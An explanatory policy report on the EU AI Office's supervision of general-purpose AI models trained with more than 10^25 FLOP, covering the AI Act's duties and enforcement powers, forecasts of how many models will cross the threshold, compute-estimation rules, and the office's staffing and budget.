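# How the EU AI Office can supervise a growing number of AI models above 10^25 FLOP

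## The 10^25 FLOP line, the duties it triggers and the AI Office's powers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

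Chapter V of the AI Act sets two tiers of duties. Every provider of a GPAI model must supply some documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have considerably more duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. A model usually enters the upper tier because of the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps).

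The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, and Article 88 requires it to give the work to its AI Office. Article 3(47) defines the office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, so the two names are legally interchangeable.

In July 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, none of which changes the articles on systemic-risk models (51 to 55), the Commission's powers over their providers (88 to 94) or fines (101). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the same. The Omnibus did change the AI Office's other work, which affects how much time it has left for supervising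 models.

### What 10^25 operations amounts to

A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

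Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2 percent above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

The rule is approximate. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. Article 51 also counts the cumulative computation used for training, so later rounds of training add to the total. Two honest engineers could put the same model on different sides of 10^25 if it is near the threshold. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on training compute. The trade outlet PPC Land reports that providers must tell the Commission both their estimate and how they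 made it.

The lower tier also has a compute criterion. An explanatory page from the European Commission puts it at more than 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language or certain other kinds of output. That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk figure, and a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would meet it.

### The legal test behind the number

The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Under Article 51(1), a GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission is to judge with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

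The comparison with the best models changes whenever a better one appears, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same unless the Commission amends it. A model can therefore be well above the threshold and well behind the best models of its day, and the presumption still holds until someone rebuts it. This mismatch causes most of the supervisor's difficulty.

A model below the 10^25 FLOP line can also become subject to these duties if the Commission decides, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts.

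### What crossing the line starts

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the high-impact test "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has budgeted the computation for a training run will usually know before the run ends that the model will meet the test, so under this wording many notifications should arrive during training.

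The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the upper tier. The article does not settle whether being two years behind the leading models counts as a specific characteristic, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

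If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it. If the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider may request a reassessment under Article 52(5), but only for new reasons and no sooner than six months after the decision. The Commission must ensure that an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models is public, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

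The substantive duties come in two layers. Article 53 applies to all GPAI models. A provider has to keep technical documentation ready for the office, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models escape the first two of these, but the exemption falls away once a model has systemic risk. Article 55 then adds four duties for systemic-risk models only:

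- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

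A provider may rely on a code of practice, currently the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025, to show that it meets these duties. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

Most large developers are outside the EU, and Article 54 requires them to appoint a representative inside it. The representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for ten years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must stop representing the provider and tell the AI Office why. This duty could be useful to the AI Office, which cannot monitor every provider itself.

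### What the office can do about a model

The Commission's powers run from asking for papers to taking a model off the market.

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation providers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline for the reply, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

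Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it, after consulting the AI Board, which has one representative per member state. The office can request access through an API (the interface programs use to query a model) or other technical means, including source code.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents these powers as steps in a sequence, with evaluation following when information proves insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert. The Act's text is slightly looser. Insufficient information is a precondition only when the office is checking compliance. When the office is investigating systemic risk, an alert can prompt an evaluation but is not required.

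Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 (but not Article 55), mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". On this reading, one of the office's most important remedies depends on its most laborious task. The Commission can get around this requirement if the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

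**Fines (Article 101).** The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking the substantive rules, failing to answer an information request, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. Those figures are in Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities and certification bodies. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, so Alphabet could face a fine of that size for refusing information or access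 as well as for unsafe conduct.

**Alerts (Article 90).** The 60-member Scientific Panel may send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and facts. The office may use its powers in response but does not have to.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let the AI Office inspect a provider's premises. The Omnibus gave it that power only for AI systems under its supervision, not for models as such.

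### When the rules apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the EU market on or after that date, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the office spent the year in between supporting implementation, receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers.

Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model can therefore be above 10^25 FLOP today and still be in its transition period. When that period ends, the number of models against which the AI Office can enforce the rules will jump, even if providers release nothing new.

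### What the office must do and what it may do

In EU legislation, "shall" creates a duty and "may" creates a power. The articles distribute these duties and powers unevenly.

| Event | The office must | The office may |
|---|---|---|
| A provider notifies a systemic-risk model | Include the model in the public list and keep the list current (Art. 52(6)) | Request documents (Art. 91) |
| A provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk | Reject the arguments if they are too weak (Art. 52(3)) | Request more evidence (Art. 91) |
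| A provider follows neither a code nor a standard | Assess its alternative means of compliance (Arts. 53(4), 55(2)) | Evaluate the model (Art. 92) |
| A provider reports a serious incident | Keep the information confidential (Art. 55(3)) | Investigate and request measures (Arts. 91–93) |
| The Scientific Panel sends an alert | Inform the AI Board before using its powers (Art. 90(2)) | Use any of those powers |
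| Nothing in particular happens | Nothing specific to that model | Monitor, request information or evaluate (Arts. 89, 91, 92) |

The work in the middle column grows with the number of models, but most of it is desk work. If ten more models cross the line, the office receives ten more notifications, makes ten more list entries and perhaps reads a few rebuttals. Articles 88 to 93 don't oblige it to carry out any extra evaluations. Other duties, such as monitoring how well codes of practice work and adopting the detailed rules for evaluations, take about the same amount of work whether there are ten systemic-risk models or a hundred.

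The office would do the work in the right-hand column to find out whether a provider's safety claims are true, and it can mostly decide how much of that work to do. Christoph suggests, for instance, that it could send an information request to every signatory of the Code of Practice as a routine baseline. That would be a sensible use of Article 91, but it would turn an optional power into work that grows with every new signatory.

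Two things limit the office's freedom to choose. First, nobody else can act in its place, because the Commission has exclusive power over GPAI models. A national authority worried about a model can only ask the Commission to act. Companies that build on a model can lodge complaints, and the Commission has opened a channel for them and another for whistleblowers, but the office decides whether to act.

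Supervising models also competes with work that has a deadline. The European Union's amendments made the office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the office to look into one of these systems, it has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not. Chapter V sets no comparable deadline for examining a model. A short-staffed office will be tempted to handle these requests first, although the new Article 64(3) requires that it receive adequate resources.

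So far the office has leaned towards its lighter powers. Wilson Sonsini reports that, according to a recent official FAQ, the office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only if these do not resolve the concern. The dialogues may intensify now that enforcement has begun. They take fewer resources than an evaluation, but each one still needs time from someone who understands the model.

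## Counting the models the AI Office has to supervise

A count could start from the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish, but no list was apparent when enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission's *Article 52* page doesn't link to one, and its announcement of enforcement doesn't mention one. The list may be elsewhere on the Commission's sites, or it may not have been published yet, since Article 52 sets no deadline.

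The AI Office should have its own count of systemic-risk models, because the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asked providers that had such a model in training or awaiting release on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. Outsiders have to start from estimates of how many models above 10^25 FLOP exist worldwide, then work out how many of those the EU would count.

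### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for 19 of the 33.

The figure of 33 describes mid-2025. The list is undated, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a count of "over 30" as of June 2025, and the list's newest entries (Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, for example) fit that date. The list also lacks the three models that led Epoch's capabilities index in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol). A newer count is hard to find, and none of the ten most recent entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides one.

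To find candidates, Epoch reviewed the releases of seven developers known to have enough hardware to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. It then searched benchmarks and leaderboards for other developers' models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above that threshold.

Estimating their compute is harder, because many developers no longer disclose it. When a developer publishes the model's size and training data, or the hardware and training time, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. It labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", while fourteen are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative".

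For many language models without disclosed details, Epoch works backwards from test scores:

1. It collects scores on standard tests, such as the question sets MMLU and GPQA, for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so it uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.
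3. It reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve, and takes the median.

Epoch checked this method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For instance, training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

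The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they use extra computation when answering, which may change how their scores relate to training compute. Epoch includes them because they probably build on a large earlier model and because OpenAI has the hardware. Its case for including the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2, from Google, is weaker still. Meta reported that its own video generator, Movie Gen, was slightly under 10^25 FLOP, users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and both companies have plenty of computing power.

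Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot rule out. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been as high as 55, not counting undisclosed models. It could also have been lower than 33, since six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their year-by-year figures are cumulative:

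| End of year | Median | 90 percent interval | New models that year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18–27 | – |
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 22 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | 32 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 | 40 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | 48 |

A supervisor should look first at the last column, which is calculated by subtraction. The number of arrivals more than doubles in three years, although the total's percentage growth slows.

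Kumar and Manning based their four-step forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models. A model qualifies as notable if it meets at least one of five criteria, such as more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. They left out 2024 because entries are added to the database late.

1. **Project the total compute used for AI.** Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year, while a 2024 forecast by Dean implies 3.4-fold growth for all AI workloads. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which produces (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.
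2. **Set aside a share for training models that developers release.** They assumed 40 percent in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research.
3. **Set the size of the largest training run.** They drew its share of the year's training compute at random, mostly between 5 and 50 percent.
4. **Divide the compute among models of different sizes.** In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of training compute, and the next tenfold band took about 9 percent. They assumed this pattern would hold, and drew models from each band until its compute ran out.

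Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. Much of the spread in the results comes from step 3, which depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is half, and at most twenty if it is 5 percent. The share ranged from 10 to 46 percent between 2020 and 2024, so past data doesn't narrow the estimate much. The weighting in step 1 is also a judgement call, as they acknowledge.

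Kumar and Manning's back-test is weaker evidence than it looks. The 90 percent intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had chosen the model's settings using data from those same years. There were also few models to predict at 10^25 FLOP. The observed count was zero until 2023, when it was four, and the model gave a median of four.

Kumar and Manning describe their medians as lower bounds, since the database leaves out models that aren't notable. The undercount is probably modest at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of dollars, so nearly all of these models should qualify as notable on cost alone. Models whose developers don't disclose their compute are more likely to be left out.

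Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run, which it projects from investment, hardware prices and training time, whereas Kumar and Manning start with a stock of compute and derive the number of models from it. Epoch then assumes a number of notable models per year, which grows by 18 percent annually in its median scenario, and draws each model's size from the historical distribution. It also counts models that share an initial training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model, which is closer to the EU's approach.

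The figures in Epoch's text are for 10^26 FLOP, where its median is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and Kumar and Manning's is 24. The two forecasts can be compared indirectly at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's median assumptions imply roughly 100 new notable models with known compute in 2028, so Kumar and Manning's 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP would be about half of them. That seems plausible, because Epoch expects even 10^26 FLOP to be average for a notable model by 2030.

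Epoch's count of 33 models in June 2025 was already above the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of that year. Epoch counted about two new models a month in 2024. If that pace continued, the total would have been 45 at the end of 2025, equal to the median forecast, and would reach 69 at the end of 2026, somewhat below the median forecast of 77. These totals are extrapolations, because no published count covers the period.

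Two other figures suggest that the upper end of the range is less likely. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is close to Dean's assumption for the stock of AI compute (2.25-fold) and far below the historical 6.3-fold. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, although Grok 3 had almost reached that size in February 2025. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch's median scenario, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. This isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, because developers may have stopped disclosing their largest runs. A slowdown in the largest runs would also matter less for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, because many of those models are far smaller than the largest.

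For planning purposes, 51 to 119 models worldwide by the end of 2026 still looks like a reasonable range.

### Which of these models the EU counts

The Commission's guidelines contain most of the rules for converting a worldwide count into an EU count. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

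The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. If the provider later fine-tunes, compresses or upgrades the model, even after release, the result still counts as the same model.

Epoch's list is only partly consistent with this. It leaves out the many fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1-405B, but it has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which may share a pre-training run. Outsiders often can't tell whether models share a run, but the AI Office can ask the providers.

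**Models not offered in the EU.** The Act covers only models that a provider places on the EU market. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, so we could easily subtract too many models. It includes offering a model through an API, a chatbot, an app or a public download site. It also includes using a model internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

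A developer that supplies a model outside the EU is also its provider if a customer builds the model into a product sold in the EU, unless the developer has clearly excluded EU use. If it has, the customer becomes the provider, and the model still counts, but under the customer's name.

Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, suggest they usually will. Text-to-video models above 10^23 FLOP meet the indicative criterion, although a model that can perform only a narrow set of tasks is still exempt.

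Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that date to a model's entire lifecycle. On that reading, a new version released in 2026 would keep the 2027 date if it came from the same pre-training run as one of those models. Nearly every model on Epoch's list, the best-known public count, has the 2027 date, so the AI Office can currently enforce the rules against almost none of them.

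A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the significantly modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

Few modifications will meet this test. Llama 3.1-405B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would need a third of that, almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than enough to train a new systemic-risk model from scratch. If the modifier can't find out or estimate a systemic-risk model's original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kumar and Manning worried that companies adding software around a model might increase the AI Office's caseload, but the compute test makes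 this unlikely.

The test leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the modification took only 22 percent as much compute as the original training. Because that is less than one third, the company would not normally become a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. The Commission could close the gap case by case, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

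Public counts miss models that developers haven't announced. The AI Office should hear about many of these early, because the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. Its list may therefore include models that the public won't hear about for months, and some that providers will later abandon.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. This can take a lot of compute, which the usual formula based on parameters and pre-training tokens leaves out. The Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, if a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, the compute used for a model's attempts during reinforcement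 learning probably counts too, although the guidelines don't address it directly.

A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Providers must keep tracking total compute after release, so a model can be added to the AI Office's caseload months later without outsiders seeing a new product.

When providers add up a model's training compute, they can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models (which score the model's attempts). They can also leave out the compute behind a larger "parent" model when they train a smaller one to imitate it, which will keep many small but capable models out of the AI Office's caseload. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

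Both forecasts count every model ever released above the threshold, including withdrawn models that a supervisor would want to subtract. A model also does not easily leave the caseload by falling behind the best models. A provider argues for an exemption when it notifies the model, and the Commission judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. The Act sets out no equivalent of the Article 52(5) reassessment for a model that entered through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind.

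### A worked example

The table below applies these corrections to Epoch's list. A "family" is a group of releases from one pre-training run, which the Commission treats as one model. The steps marked "assumed" illustrate the arithmetic and are not findings about the companies.

| Step | Releases | Families | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, mid-2025 | 33 | not known | 12 |
| Remove Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training | 32 | not known | 12 |
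| Remove the models of Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei (assumed not offered in the EU) | 29 | not known | 9 |
| Group o1 and o3 with GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (assumed shared pre-training) | 29 | 26 | 9 |
| Enforceable before 2 August 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforceable from 2 August 2027, if still on the market | up to 29 | up to 26 | up to 9 |

Llama 4 Behemoth should be counted separately. If Meta was still training it in August 2025 and planned to offer it in the EU, the transition period would not apply, and Meta should have notified the AI Office about the model that month.

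The same approach gives a rough estimate of the current caseload. At two new models a month, Epoch's count of 33 would have grown to about 37 by August 2025. Subtracting those 37 from Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 leaves 40 newer models worldwide, with a range of 14 to 82. The table groups 33 releases into 26 families, a ratio of 0.79. At that ratio, the 40 newer models amount to about 32 models in the Commission's sense that are already subject to enforcement, with a range of 11 to 65.

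In August 2027, up to 29 older models would join them. By the end of 2028 the total would be about 130, with a range of 81 to 241, minus any withdrawn models. The ratio is the weakest part of this calculation, and the AI Office could replace it with real figures from the notifications it receives. Undisclosed models and later training would raise the numbers.

The number of providers is harder to predict. Neither forecast covers it, and Epoch lists it as a priority for future work. The number of providers will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because the same companies keep releasing new models.

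The AI Office needs to count both models and providers, because some duties apply to each model and others to the company. A provider must document every model and assess its risks separately, but it can write one copyright policy for all of them and reuse some of its safety measures. A ninth model from OpenAI would bring the office new documents from a company it already knows, while a new provider's first model would also require the office to learn how that company manages risk.

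## Matching staff and budget to the caseload

Most of the people who supervise systemic-risk models work in the AI Office's AI Safety unit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists five other units. The Regulation and Compliance unit shares the enforcement work. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science, and judging by the office's list of tasks, they mostly promote the development and use of AI. The staff total that officials quote covers the whole office and is about four times the number of people in the AI Safety unit.

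### How many people supervise the models

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the highest staffing figures. After news about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI Safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

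The counts from the end of July are slightly lower. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of Politico's reporting, reports 37. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official gives 38 for that unit, 34 for Regulation and Compliance, and 145 for the whole office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 for the two units together, which fits 34 plus 37.

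All of these figures describe the same unit, and normal arrivals and departures would explain a difference of one or two. The gap between "more than 40" in June and 36 to 38 in July is harder to explain. Some people may have left, and Politico confirmed the departure of one specialist, who had earlier tested models for OpenAI as a consultant. Virkkunen may also have counted vacancies or trainees. The July figures are safer for planning because they are more recent and several outlets reported them separately.

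### The 38 extra posts

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. It would be easy to conclude that the AI Safety unit was about to double in size. (By coincidence, 38 is also the Commission official's figure for the unit's existing staff.)

The number matches a request in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its original proposal for the 2026 amendments. The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. It planned to move 15 of them from existing staff: five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, five officials, three contract agents for a test environment for AI systems, and two people to run IT tools. The other 38 would be new.

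The Commission asked for these people to supervise AI systems, not models. It wrote that its staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". That was an argument for more staff, but it also implies that the Commission thought it had enough people to supervise models in November 2025, nine months before it could enforce the rules.

The new posts were still empty when enforcement began. According to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract positions in both enforcement units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος also reports that the increase will come in 2027. The Commission originally budgeted six months of salaries for 2026, so recruitment is at least half a year behind that plan. Some of the recruits may work on models, since the AI Safety unit is one of the two hiring, but neither outlet reports how the posts will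 be divided.

The proposal put the cost of all 53 posts at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Most of this was to come from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology, and none from fees on providers. The European Commission planned to move money within the programme, including from its AI budget line.

The amended Act requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Parliament and the member states still set the amount in the annual budget, so the office can cite the Act when it argues for more money but isn't guaranteed any particular sum.

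### Why hiring is slow

In autumn 2025, the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in July 2026 the office had 145.

Pay is one reason. Job postings for the office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. Transformer calls this decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete for people from the private sector. The Commission's budget for the new posts set aside €4.86 million in 2027 for 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each.

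The contracts also make the jobs less attractive. Of those 48 posts, 43 were for contract agents, who don't have the permanent status of officials, and five were for experts on loan from national governments. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain, told Politico that the office needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. A specialist who left a good industry job to move to Brussels would be accepting both lower pay and less security.

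The procedure also takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. Politis has since reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, presumably the same role.

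The AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole AI Office, stood in. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecoms policy and technology funding, but no specific experience in AI safety. This may matter less than it seems if his staff have the technical knowledge, because the unit needs a head who can get contracts, legal decisions and budgets through the Commission.

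The pool of candidates is small. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and Baneth suspects that there is also an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that Europe has few specialists of this kind and that many of them prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

The office has still attracted good people, including researchers from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has also lost some, including at least two who moved to the UK institute in 2025. The citizenship rule and the pay scales apply across the Commission, so the AI Office can't waive them. It has more control over the speed of its hiring and the work it offers.

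### What the 2026 amendments added

The main addition is supervising AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are built by the developer of the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the office's exclusive competence over these systems began on 2 August 2026, the day it gained its enforcement powers over models.

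National authorities still supervise some systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, mentions exceptions for border control authorities and financial institutions.

In its proposal, the European Commission described the work as follows:

- examine documentation, datasets and, where necessary, the source code of high-risk systems;
- supervise tests of AI systems in real-world conditions;
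- deal with complaints, serious incidents and corrective measures;
- check systems that their providers have classified as not high-risk;
- carry out conformity assessments, for systems that need an outside assessment before they can go on sale;
- impose penalties.

Conformity assessments could disrupt model supervision more than the other tasks would, because a company could not sell its product until it received the result.

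Most of this work hasn't started. The rules for standalone high-risk systems apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Until then, the office mainly has to enforce the bans on certain practices and the new transparency rules, such as the requirement to label deepfakes. Staff who arrive during 2027 could therefore be in place before most of the new work begins.

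The second half of 2027 will probably be difficult, because the transition period for older models ends on 2 August and the first high-risk duties begin four months later. If recruitment is delayed again, the same staff will have to handle both.

The Commission expects some savings from this arrangement, since staff who evaluate a provider's model will understand its products better, and vice versa. That's plausible, especially for incidents in which investigators can't tell whether the model or the software around it is at fault. The proposal still asked for 53 people, so the Commission evidently didn't expect the savings to offset all the extra work.

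The Commission had planned to open an EU-level "regulatory sandbox" in 2028 to let companies try out AI systems under supervision. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments, the office "may" establish one, so this addition is optional. A short-staffed office could postpone it and keep those three posts for enforcement.

### Calls for more staff

On 18 May 2026, five MEPs wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resourcing trajectory "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The Next Web names them as Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin. They come from several political groups on both sides of the Parliament.

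The Commission doesn't appear to have published a reply. Virkkunen's answer to Müller the following month came closest, but it described the office's existing staff, while the five MEPs were worried about its growth. The job advertisements in July were a more practical response, although the Commission had planned those posts long before the letter.

In December 2024, Voss argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people, nearly three times the 71 they had in mid-2026.

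The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030 and finds that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. Christoph reports both points but doesn't explain how Pour Demain calculated the 160. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short item on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter.

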